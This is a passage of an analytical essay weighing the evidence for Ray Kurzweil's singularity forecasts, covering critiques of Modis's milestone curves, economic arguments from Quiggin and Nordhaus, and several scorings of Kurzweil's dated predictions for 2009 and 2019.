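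Critics object that such a line would appear even if nothing had accelerated. If someone picks three events from 10 to 100 years ago, three from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and so on back to the big bang, the gaps between events will shrink towards the present because of how that person chose them. Modis's list has just under three milestones for each power of ten. People might easily choose events in this pattern without meaning to, since they know far more about the last century than about any century of the Bronze Age.

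The line also leads to whatever date its author treats as the present. If we remove the twentieth century from Modis's list and count back from 1900, the last four milestones are 2,337, 1,340, 439 and 123 years old. The gaps between them still shrink, so someone in 1900 could have used the list to argue that a singularity was near. That person would probably also have added the telegraph and the railways, which would have made the line straighter.

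Modis himself concedes that fading memory alone could explain the exponential pattern in his data. A woman once told him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison, or anyone a thousand years from now, would agree.

Modis also acknowledges weaknesses in the timelines. Only 12 of the 15 were independent. One came without dates, so he added them, another consisted of his own guesses, and a third came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. The dates are averages over each cluster and can change considerably. Modis dated the domestication of fire to 325,000 years ago in his 2012 list and to 700,000 years ago in a 2025 paper.

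Kurzweil answered the charge of picking convenient events by using many lists by different people. This corrects for one author's tastes, but the lists all come from people living at about the same time, so they share a bias towards recent events. A reader commenting on *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), a blog post by the Australian economist John Quiggin, complained that a chart combining the solar system, the wheel and democracy reflected a parochial view of history.

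The objection is right about the chart, but it doesn't refute the idea that technology has sped up. Stone tools changed very little over hundreds of thousands of years, and archaeologists haven't overlooked an invention from that period as important as the printing press. But the chart can't show how fast the acceleration is or whether it follows a single law. This doesn't affect Kurzweil's dates, which he derived from the price-performance of computers, but it removes much of his evidence that computing is one example of a universal pattern.

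### Modis's S-curve

Modis uses the same milestones to estimate how much change each one brought. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all 28 were equally important, which gives

change = importance / years until the next milestone.

Each milestone therefore counts as a larger change as the gaps between milestones shrink. Modis fitted two curves to the results, measuring time by milestone number instead of calendar year. One was an exponential, and the other was the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate along an S-curve. The bell-shaped curve implied that total change had reached 50.1 per cent of its ceiling in 1990. The two curves fit the past about equally well, but they give very different dates for the next milestones.

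| Milestone | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

If the exponential had held, new milestones would have arrived every six days by 2022, and change would have become infinite less than a year later. Neither happened, so this exponential was wrong. Its failure suggests that people should not extend the milestone chart into the future. It doesn't count directly against Kurzweil's forecast for 2045, because he never based that date on this curve.

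The S-curve has also been inaccurate. In his 2024 paper, Modis wrote that no milestone comparable to the internet or nuclear energy had appeared for 25 years. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as one. That is ten years earlier than his S-curve had implied and 14 years later than the exponential had. By his formula, the shorter wait for AI also makes the internet milestone a bigger change than any before it.

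Modis kept the S-curve and refitted it to 14 milestones beginning with fire. The peak moved from the mid-1990s to about the present, and the next milestone moved to around 2050. The new fit is close, but an S-curve looks almost identical to an exponential until it approaches its midpoint, so it is hard to tell from the data where the ceiling is. If another major milestone came in 2035, Modis could move the peak again. The new study also depends on a judgement that AI is as important as the printing press, and 25 of its 128 events came from ChatGPT, although Modis checked and edited them.

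Modis also argues more generally, without relying on milestones, that all natural growth follows S-curves and that a trend which seems to be taking off usually has only about a sevenfold to fourteenfold increase left. Kurzweil accepts that each exponential ends, as Scott Aaronson also notes in *The Singularity Is Far*, but he expects a new technical method to take over when an old one is exhausted. Modis replies that a chain of small S-curves adds up to a large one, which must level off too.

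Both men can be right about this, because they disagree only about when the large curve will level off. In the comments on Quiggin's *Singularity draft review* (2005), one reader argued that anyone who accepts a limit is only guessing where it lies. A defender of Kurzweil replied by citing the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10^50 calculations per second. The first reader called this highly speculative, but a much better argument than a century of past growth. Manufacturing capacity and budgets could still impose a far lower limit than physics does.

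Modis's examples show how hard it is to estimate a ceiling. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent of the population, but by 2024 about two thirds of all people were online. He also presented American oil production as a textbook S-curve. Drillers have since raised it to record levels with hydraulic fracturing, a new method that arrived just as the old ones were declining. This is a strong example of one paradigm replacing another, as Kurzweil describes, although a successor in oil doesn't guarantee one in computing.

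### Counting innovations and the people who make them

The physicist Jonathan Huebner tried to measure the pace of innovation directly. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he counted the innovations in each period from a published history of science and technology with more than 7,000 entries, and divided by the world's population. He also counted American patents per person. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* reports that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 on the first measure and around 1916 on the second. The article criticizes Kurzweil's forecasts but describes Huebner as sounding just as eccentric.

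Kurzweil claimed in 2001 that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade, a thousandfold increase in a century. He also wrote that the first twenty years of the twentieth century brought more progress than the whole of the nineteenth. Huebner's count shows no such acceleration. He divided by population, which roughly quadrupled during the twentieth century, so a fall in innovations per head could hide a rise in the total, but not a thousandfold rise.

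Kurzweil replied that Huebner's list was arbitrary and could not measure innovation. He was right that it treats a minor gadget and a major discovery as equal, and that historians need time to recognise which recent inventions matter. But his objection also weakens his own milestone chart, which relies on lists of events that people judged important. Modis's contributors favoured recent events and Huebner's historians may have missed them, so the two counts show opposite trends, and neither is good evidence that innovation is speeding up or slowing down.

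Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the effort behind a known result. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it and called this ratio research productivity. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. They found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine.

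This casts doubt on Kurzweil's explanation of the trend. In his model, the growth rate of knowledge rises in proportion to spending on computing. If research spending worked the same way, an 18-fold increase would have cut the doubling time of transistor density from two years to about six weeks, but the doubling time stayed at about two years. The comparison is rough, because spending on chip research is not the same as spending on computers, and price-performance can improve faster than density. Still, it suggests that companies kept Moore's law going by hiring more people as new ideas became harder to find.

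The number of human researchers can't grow at this rate for ever. An 18-fold increase in just over forty years is about 7 per cent a year, far faster than the population grows. Kurzweil could answer that machines will do the research, so the supply of researchers will grow with the supply of computing. This is a serious reply, and if it is right, the feedback he describes could become much stronger than it was in the twentieth century. But the history of chips can't confirm a claim about future machines.

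The best independent support for Kurzweil comes from studies of how technologies have improved. In *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (2011), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues examined six long records of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of them going back to the nineteenth century. In all six, the researchers could reject a steady exponential but not a curve with shrinking doubling times. The upward bend in Kurzweil's curve therefore isn't just an effect of the 49 machines he chose.

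In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues studied the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals and energy equipment as well as electronics. They tested which of six formulas best predicted the later part of each cost record from the earlier part. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, predicted best. The general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls exponentially over time, was a close second.

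The two formulas did almost equally well because production tended to grow exponentially. Suppose a product gets 20 per cent cheaper with every doubling of total production. If that total doubles every year, the cost falls 20 per cent a year. If sales slow and the doubling takes four years, the cost falls only about 5 per cent a year. Someone who saw only the first period might easily think the smooth exponential decline depended only on time, when it depends on people continuing to buy much more of the product.

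These findings are compatible with Bloom's, because Nagy and Farmer measured how much technologies improved, while Bloom measured the effort needed to improve them. Kurzweil is right that information technology has grown exponentially or faster over a long period, but he has much weaker evidence that the growth sustains itself.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves questioned whether neuroscience could advance as quickly as Kurzweil's forecasts required. Their article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, appeared in MIT Technology Review as supporters of the idea prepared to meet in New York, according to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. Allen had founded an institute for brain research.

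According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Engineers could get the software by understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought that none of these approaches would succeed by 2045, and that the first would require a massive acceleration in brain science.

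They expected the opposite because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say the brain is "getting harder" to understand as researchers learn more, because a closer look reveals more variation among neurons. A new microscope can double the data and raise ten new questions for each one it answers.

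Allen and Greaves also pointed out that the law of accelerating returns describes what people have done in the past and, unlike a law of physics, may stop holding.

Kurzweil answered the same month in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He compared his law to the gas laws, which are reliable even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He argued that the overall trend in computing can likewise be predictable even though individual projects are not. The analogy is weaker than it looks. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules, and even a small bottle contains an enormous number of them. Only a few companies make the world's most advanced chips, and no theory explains why their combined efforts must produce a doubling on schedule.

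Kurzweil repeated his argument about the brain from the small size of the genome, which he now put at about 50 million bytes when compressed. The argument is a fair reply to anyone who thinks evolution designed each connection individually, but a small genome doesn't make the brain's design easy to work out. The sequence of a typical protein fits in a few hundred bytes, yet biologists spent about fifty years looking for a reliable way to predict the protein's folded shape from it.

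Kurzweil also denied that software improves slowly. He cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about one minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. Researchers already knew what a correct solution to this problem looked like and could measure how long a program took to find it, but they had no comparable way to measure how close they were to understanding the brain.

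Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, questioned whether understanding was necessary, arguing that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. This would be Allen and Greaves's second route, duplication. It still requires scanners and brain models good enough to copy whatever matters, and someone who doesn't understand the brain may not know what can safely be left out.

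The complexity brake is a good objection to Kurzweil's timetable for brain science, since he never showed that understanding grows as quickly as data. It is a much weaker objection to the 2029 date, because it rests on the assumption, which Kurzweil largely shared, that engineers need to understand the brain in detail. The language models that later revived interest in his date advanced without the detailed theory of the brain that Allen and Greaves thought would take so long. Engineers built networks only loosely inspired by the brain and trained them on text.

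### Faster computers, slower economies

Economists have asked what happens if Kurzweil is right about computing but the rest of the economy does not keep up. Even very fast growth in one input may do little for the final product if something else holds it back. Exponential growth can also be slow. Princeton CITP gives the example of a savings account paying 1 per cent interest, which grows exponentially without making its owner rich.

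Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine of them spent waiting for a computer. Making the computer a thousand times faster cuts the job to about an hour, and making it a million times faster saves only another half a minute. Programmers call this Amdahl's law. One of Quiggin's readers, whose company sold image-processing software to printers, reported that the speed of the work had doubled about once a decade, although processors had improved much faster.

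Some tasks also need exponentially more computing to keep improving by the same amount. Quiggin gives the example of weather forecasting. If each extra day of accurate forecasting took ten times the computation, a thousandfold increase in computing power would add only three days.

Quiggin made these points in a review of Kurzweil's 2005 book. He found its claims about biotechnology and nanotechnology unconvincing and took only the appeal to Moore's law seriously. His copy had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time. Kurzweil's supporters could answer that people will one day assemble goods at home from raw atoms, but this reply depends on the nanotechnology Quiggin doubted.

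His main argument concerns the price elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much purchases rise when the price falls. He had already made it in July 2005, in *Elasticity and progress*. If the price halves and the elasticity is 0.5, people buy about 41 per cent more computing but spend 29 per cent less on it. If the elasticity is 1.5, they buy almost three times as much and spend 41 per cent more.

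If the elasticity is below one, computing becomes almost free and shrinks as a share of the economy, which then grows at the pace of its other sectors. Computing spreads into more activities if the elasticity is above one, and their growth jumps to the pace of Moore's law. Quiggin thought this had already happened in communications, where he estimated that progress rose from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent after about 1990. His example, a move from 2,400-baud modems to megabit broadband in 15 years, works out at nearer 50 per cent a year if the broadband ran at one megabit per second, which is still about ten times the earlier rate.

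He called the result a "knife-edge", because only an elasticity very close to one would keep the economy growing steadily at about 3 per cent. We can see how this works in an invented economy where computing starts with 5 per cent of all income and the other inputs never grow. Let C be the amount of computing and Y be output, both starting at 1. A standard formula gives

Y = (0.05 × C^r + 0.95)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/s.

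Here s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily computing can replace the other inputs. When s is 1, the formula becomes Y = C^0.05. As in Quiggin's argument, computing's share of income rises only if s is above 1. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| Elasticity | Computing × 1,000 | Computing × 1 million | Computing × 1 billion | Computing's final share of income |
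|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | almost none |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5% |
| 1.05 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 12% |
| 1.25 | 2.0 | 16 | about 1,200 | 77% |

If computing doubles every year, each column to the right represents ten more years. With an elasticity of 0.5, thirty years of perfect exponential growth in computing make the economy about 5 per cent larger. With an elasticity of 1, output grows by a steady 3.5 per cent a year. With 1.25, it grows by about 7 per cent a year in the first decade and more than 50 per cent a year in the third. The threshold at 1 is less sharp than Quiggin's name for it suggests, because with an elasticity of 1.05 growth accelerates only mildly for decades.

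Quiggin judged in 2005 that the actual elasticity was a little above one, because information technology had increased its share of investment while remaining a small part of the economy. He was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but thought even a small chance of such rapid growth was worth planning for.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, turned the question into a set of tests. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, also concludes that the outcome depends on how well information can replace conventional inputs. In a simulation described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, he holds labour constant, makes capital 10 per cent more effective every year and sets the elasticity of substitution at 1.25. Economic growth then accelerates, even though innovation stays at a constant rate, because a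 growing share of income comes from the improving part of the economy.

If the real economy were on this path, several statistics should have been moving in a particular direction. Nordhaus checked six:

- Productivity growth should have been speeding up, but it was slowing.
- Wage growth should also have been speeding up, and it too was slowing.
- The prices of capital goods should have been falling faster and faster, but they were not.
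- The stock of capital should have been growing relative to output, but it was shrinking slightly.
- Capital's share of national income should have been rising towards 100 per cent. It was rising, but slowly.
- Information technology should have been taking up a growing share of all capital. It was, but this was slow as well.

Four of the six predictions therefore failed. The other two trends would take about a century to reach the levels the model requires. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Nordhaus concluded there would be no singularity before 2100.

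Kurzweil has long argued that economic statistics miss much of what computing adds. A phone sold for a few hundred dollars counts as a few hundred dollars of output, even if it does things no amount of money could have bought thirty years earlier. His argument is reasonable, but statisticians also understated the value of antibiotics and electric light. For there to be an acceleration that Nordhaus's figures miss, the unmeasured value would have to be growing very quickly, and Kurzweil would need a way to measure it.

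The tests are better evidence about the economy before 2015 than about 2045. In the table above, an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 only doubles while computing grows a thousandfold, so the early stages of an explosion can look fairly ordinary. The elasticity can also change, because a machine that could do a clerk's whole job would replace the clerk, while a computer that does only the arithmetic would not. Nordhaus measured an economy in which very few machines could do a whole job. His results are strong evidence against the idea that cheaper computing alone produces an economic singularity, but they can't be used to predict when machines will be able to do most work.

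In October 2026 Quiggin republished his review as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle placing superhuman AI twenty years away, "like fusion power". He noted that Kurzweil had anticipated in his book nearly all the claims people were now making about AI. In November he reposted the review under its old title, *The singularity and the knife-edge*, and applied the argument to companies building data centres. The price of using AI models was falling and demand was growing quickly, but he doubted that demand would grow fast enough to repay the investment.

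He described two possible outcomes. If super-intelligent agents became real, AI could grow until it took over the economy. Otherwise it might transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, but change most others little, in which case investors would lose most of their money. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible" but thought nobody could be sure.

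## 2010 to 2022: grading the dated predictions

Many of Kurzweil's forecasts have come due, so people can judge his record as well as his reasoning. The most detailed, in his 1999 book, describe life in 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil gives himself 86 per cent for 2009, while two groups of volunteers who graded the same chapter gave him 42 and 30 per cent. Most of the gap seems to come from how Kurzweil and the volunteers read his words and counted his predictions. They disagreed much less about what had happened.

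### Kurzweil's own count

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) grades 147 predictions for 2009. He rates 115 (78 per cent) correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups together make up 86 per cent.

The 86 per cent score covers one chapter of one book, with forecasts about ten years ahead, so it doesn't measure how well Kurzweil forecasts thirty years ahead, as he did with the Turing test. But the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, later presented it as the score for everything Kurzweil had predicted since the 1990s.

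This was Kurzweil's second count of his predictions for 2009. John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, reports in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) that Kurzweil had found only 108 earlier that year, when replying to a blogger who thought seven were wrong.

| Kurzweil's verdict | Early 2010 | October 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89 | 115 |
| Essentially correct | 13 | 12 |
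| Partially correct | 3 | 17 |
| Wrong, or about ten years off | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 108 | 147 |

When Kurzweil graded the same book a second time, he divided it into more predictions. His score fell from 94 to 86 per cent, mainly because he counted 14 more predictions as only partly right.

Kurzweil counted a prediction as "essentially correct" if it came true in 2010 or 2011. He thinks this is fair because the book gives dates only by decade. But he also counted some predictions that had not yet come true but that he considered "likely to come true in the next year or couple of years".

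Kurzweil applies the same reasoning to his wager with Kapor. In a film he made, a computer-generated character called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then win the money, but says his own vision would still be essentially correct because Kapor's criticism implies that it is wrong by centuries. This overstates Kapor's position, since Kapor had left open when a machine might pass.

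Kurzweil had forecast that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. When he described this forecast as off by a few years, Daniel Lyons of Newsweek called it "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil answered, in a reply reproduced by the Foresight Institute, that IBM was already building such a machine and would start running it in 2012. Both men's descriptions are reasonable, because an error of a few years can also be a large error in quantity if the quantity grows exponentially. IBM's design was nearly eight times faster than the fastest computer of late 2010, but a factor of eight is only three doublings.

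### Rennie and Knapp

Rennie thought that Kurzweil's clearest successes often lacked originality and that most of his other predictions had too many loopholes to be proved wrong. In a 2005 talk, for example, Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to embed in clothing and surroundings. If he meant this literally, he was wrong. If he meant that phones and other small devices would take over much of a computer's work, that had started before his talk, since BlackBerry and Treo smartphones came out in 2002.

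In March 2012, Alex Knapp of Forbes examined 12 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and called them mostly inaccurate. Kurzweil had forecast that better computers would bring continued economic expansion. Knapp, as quoted in The New Atlantis, pointed to the collapse of technology shares and a decade of stagnation, and called the prediction "wrong in every way".

Kurzweil replied the next day. *33rd Square*, a technology blog, printed much of the reply in *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012). He complained that Knapp had looked at only 12 of his 147 predictions and had judged even those unfairly. Kurzweil had forecast that people would create most text by dictation. He rated this partially correct, while Knapp called it "not even close". Kurzweil answered that many people now dictated messages to their phones, and that a spoken request to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was text too.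 These examples support a claim that dictation had become popular, but not his forecast that it would overtake typing.

They also disagreed about medicine. Kurzweil had predicted that bioengineered treatments would reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease. Knapp took "bioengineered" to mean gene therapy. Kurzweil reasonably considered this too narrow and listed stem-cell treatments for damaged hearts and cancer drugs that target genetic triggers. But the prediction was about deaths, and his list doesn't show how many deaths these treatments prevented.

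Kurzweil tended to defend even the predictions he marked wrong. He had predicted self-driving cars for 2009 and rated this as one of his three failures because the technology was still experimental. But he added that the prediction was not entirely wrong, since Google's cars had driven more than 200,000 miles in traffic, and that people had praised him for making it.

### Volunteers grade the 2009 chapter

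Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher who studied the record of AI forecasts, wanted a fairer test. He first chose ten paragraphs at random from the 63 in the 2009 chapter. Like Kurzweil, he accepted predictions that had come true by the end of 2011. He judged five paragraphs true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify.

Ten predictions is a small sample, but it was enough to cast serious doubt on the 86 per cent figure. If we start with no opinion about what share of the predictions is true, and treat the unclassifiable one as equally likely to be true or false, the average estimate of the share is 6/11, or 55 per cent. The probability that the share is 86 per cent or higher is below 1 per cent.

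Other people scored the same ten paragraphs differently. One reader gave Kurzweil four out of ten and thought that was generous. Another, who required every part of a prediction to be basically right, gave him one or two. Armstrong gave some credit if most of a prediction was right, and was surprised by the difference because he had thought he was being strict.

Armstrong then divided the chapter into 172 statements for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) and asked volunteers to rate them as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine volunteers rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. One of them assessed every statement, so Armstrong also calculated an average that weighted each volunteer equally, which made very little difference. A second group, organised through the volunteering website Youtopia, was harsher, rating 30 per cent true or weakly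 true and 57 per cent false or weakly false.

Armstrong thought even 30 per cent was a respectable result for forecasts this specific. His main complaint was that Kurzweil was very poor at assessing his own accuracy.

### The predictions for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the chapter on 2019, which he divided into 105 statements. For *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told volunteers to judge the world as it was in 2019 and ignore the effects of Covid. Thirty-four people returned 3,078 assessments, and 24 of them rated every statement.

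They did much worse for Kurzweil than the earlier volunteers. According to Slashdot, the assessments were 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

| Who graded | Year described | Predictions counted | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
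| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The assessors agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they called false and all of which were about virtual reality or realistic images of distant people. Kurzweil had expected phone calls to routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, so realistic that people could not tell whether someone was really in the room. He had also expected a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch, which people would use for medical examinations and sex and would often prefer to touching someone nearby.

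Some of his hardware forecasts failed just as badly. He predicted that three-dimensional carbon nanotube lattices would be a common form of computer circuitry by 2019, but manufacturers were still making chips from silicon.

The best-scoring statement was "The existence of the human underclass continues as an issue." Its average rating was 1.3, where 1 means true and 5 means false. The next best, at 1.4, was a forecast, impressive for 1999, that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption but privacy would remain a major political issue, with databases recording almost everything a person did.

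Kurzweil also did better on software. One reader, who had graded his earlier predictions too, thought he tended to overestimate how much hardware and biology would change. The reader credited him with foreseeing machine translation of ordinary conversation and glasses that display live captions, although these had become practical only in the last few years.

Changes outside technology could also determine whether a prediction was judged correct. Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would be remote. Another reader pointed out that both forecasts were false in 2019 and true in 2020. The technology had existed for years, but most people chose not to use it until the pandemic forced them to.

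### Four predictions and how to read them

Kurzweil marked his prediction for 2009 that "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct because he counted music players, cameras and phones as portable computers. He also counted touchscreen devices that display a keyboard when someone needs to type. A grader who took "portable computers" to mean laptops would have marked it false, because every laptop still had a keyboard. Kurzweil has a good argument for his reading, since the full passage describes devices that make phone calls and give directions.

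Kurzweil predicted that "People typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", and he called this essentially correct. He gave the example of someone at a desk with a phone, a camera and a music player in their pockets and a printer nearby, and he counted each of the several cores in a modern processor as a computer. Rennie doubted that many people carried a dozen. One of Armstrong's readers objected that a processor with several cores is still one computer, and that nobody in 1990 would have counted the cores separately.

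Kurzweil predicted that "three-dimensional chips are commonly used." In early 2010 he defended the prediction by claiming that many, if not most, semiconductors were already three-dimensional. In his October report he narrowed the claim to most chips for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices. Rennie called the technology a niche product and cited a forecast that even by 2015 it would account for about 6 per cent of the semiconductor market outside memory. Kurzweil cited a similar forecast of 6 per cent, apparently as support. They broadly agreed about the market but disagreed about the meaning of "commonly".

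Kurzweil predicted, "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel." Armstrong marked this false, since no country had highways that steered ordinary traffic. But Kurzweil's next sentence says that local roads are still mostly conventional, which is true. A grader could therefore give him no credit for the two sentences, or count one success and one failure.

A lot of the disagreement comes from words like "common," "typical" and "ubiquitous." The reader who objected to counting cores thought Kurzweil used "common" for anything on sale and "typical" for anything that no longer surprised people. Armstrong had trouble with "ubiquitous" in a forecast about talking to computers. He gave the forecast partial credit because most people knew someone who had Siri, while others complained that most people didn't have it themselves.

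The standard deviation of the 2020 ratings, a measure of how much raters disagreed, averaged 0.97 across statements. It would be 0 if everyone agreed and 2 if half said true and half said false. It reached 1.7 for a claim that computing was everywhere, so that a student without a computer was "rarely an issue". It was 1.6 for a claim that electronic devices had "fully replaced" spinning disks, which a strict reader could call false if even one disk drive survived.

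### What counts as one prediction

Graders have divided the 2009 chapter into 63, 108, 147 and 172 parts. Kurzweil's own divisions aren't consistent. One sentence in the book says that people mainly use portable computers, which have become much lighter and thinner. He counts this as two predictions and marks both correct. But he counts the next statement, that personal computers come in many shapes and are commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery, as one prediction. If he had split it too, critics could have scored the easy success about shapes separately from the doubtful claim about clothing and jewellery.

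Linked predictions make the problem worse. Three of the five unanimous failures for 2019 depend on the artificial sense of touch. Without that technology, nobody could use it for medical examinations or prefer it to the real thing, so its absence counted as three failures.

How a grader counts related failures can change the percentage a lot. If three of ten predictions are true, three are false for unrelated reasons and four are false because one device doesn't exist, the forecaster scores 30 per cent. Counting those four as a single failure raises the score to three out of seven, or 43 per cent.

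Linked predictions can also improve a forecaster's score. Someone who correctly expects chips to improve can make separate predictions about phones, laptops and supercomputers and be credited with three successes. Kurzweil made many forecasts about computers getting smaller and cheaper, so his successes are linked as well as his failures. Counting either gives us less evidence about his forecasting than the same number of independent predictions would.

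### Easy forecasts and the missing baseline

A forecaster can raise his score by predicting things almost everyone expects. Someone who gets three of ten hard forecasts right and adds ten near-certainties that all come true raises his accuracy from 30 to 65 per cent. Armstrong told his 2020 volunteers to ignore how trivial a prediction was, giving the example that "people will breathe oxygen" counts as true. This simplified their task, but the scores therefore don't measure insight.

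It is also hard to judge in hindsight which predictions were easy to make. People often praise Kurzweil for predicting in 1990 that the public would use computer networks for information and shopping. Rennie found that millions of people in France already did. The French government had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals since 1981, and by 1987 they were using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. In the United States, about 750,000 people subscribed to similar services. Kurzweil still deserves some credit for expecting these services to spread, because an American newspaper wrote in 1987 that hopes for an electronic society had "proved illusory".

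To judge whether 42 per cent is good, we need to know what other people would have scored. Armstrong wrote that even 30 per cent was much better than chance. When a reader asked how to calculate the chance rate, the reply was that the claim was a subjective impression, because the predictions were too varied to have a proper base rate. A comparison with random guesses wouldn't be very useful anyway, since any adult knows enough about the world to beat them.

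Readers suggested better tests. In one, Kurzweil would write new predictions, ordinary people would mark which ones they believed, and someone would compare the results ten years later. Another reader, who had marked agreement and disagreement in the margins of the 1999 book as a high-school student, thought the same test might be possible with the old predictions. In both cases, though, people would be judging a list of forecasts, which is easier than coming up with one.

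A third suggestion is to test whether graders tend to agree with vague statements regardless of what they claim. Some graders would see the original predictions and others would see the opposites, such as "Technology X will not be ubiquitous". If the shares who accepted the two versions added up to more than 100 per cent, this would show that tendency.

Nobody has done this, so we don't know how much the graders' attitudes affected the scores. Kurzweil had an interest in a high score. Some of Armstrong's readers suspected the opposite bias in the volunteers, who might not know about the latest products or might be afraid of seeming gullible. Critics can be careless too. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, dismissed a forecast about tiny flying weapons because the public had not heard of any, which is weak evidence about what armies possess.

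### Luu and Karnofsky

In 2022 two writers drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wanted to know whether long-range forecasts were reliable enough to guide decisions. Using Armstrong's two studies, he placed Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine", judging his predictions too aggressive overall but with some notable successes.

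Dan Luu, a software engineer, gave Kurzweil a score of 7 per cent. He graded the Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that Diamandis had cited, as it stood at the time of Diamandis's article. Luu scored each prediction as written and gave no credit for getting the general direction right. He accused Karnofsky of rounding up by adding "weakly true" predictions to the "true" ones, since in his view a statement that is only weakly true is false as written.

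Applying Luu's rule to the 2020 study would cut Kurzweil's score from 24 per cent to 12. The remaining gap between 12 and 7 could easily come from the choice of predictions. Wikipedia's editors probably preferred striking forecasts to dull ones, and striking forecasts are more likely to fail.

Luu also compared Kurzweil with other forecasters, which the other studies did not do. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10, so Kurzweil was in the same range as other professional futurists. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50 per cent, with four and a half points out of nine. Nine is a very small sample, and Yegge was mostly forecasting five to ten years ahead in his own industry. Still, Luu compared these forecasts with Kurzweil's shorter-range ones and thought the difference was real.

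Luu attributed the difference in accuracy to the forecasters' methods. The accurate forecasters knew their subjects in detail and examined their past mistakes closely, whereas Kurzweil applied one idea, exponential growth, to almost everything. Kurzweil's October report supports Luu's complaint about mistakes well, since Kurzweil spends many pages defending his predictions and draws few lessons from the failures.

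Yegge thought people had scored his predictions a little too generously, and he gave himself a lower score than Luu had. A reader also found an error in one of Luu's examples of a futurist's bad predictions. Luu called it fairly major but didn't think it changed his conclusion.

Karnofsky's milder standard is reasonable for getting a rough idea of where technology is going, but less suitable for judging a date. Kurzweil says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, and he wanted his own to suit the world that would exist when he finished them. Rennie pointed out that a company that had followed Kurzweil's 1999 timetable for robot drivers or live translation could have been in serious trouble.

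### Right, but ten years early?

Some of Kurzweil's supporters argue that his predictions are right but about ten years early, and that his description of 2009 fits 2019 fairly well. One of Armstrong's readers thought it more likely that everything takes twice as long as Kurzweil expects. He gave that theory a 25 per cent chance of being right and the ten-year theory 15 per cent.

The 2009 chapter can't show which of the two theories is right. Kurzweil wrote it about ten years ahead, so its predictions would come true in 2019 whether they came ten years late or took twice as long as he expected. The two theories differ more for his longer forecasts.

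| Forecast | Stated | Kurzweil's date | Ten years late | Twice the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
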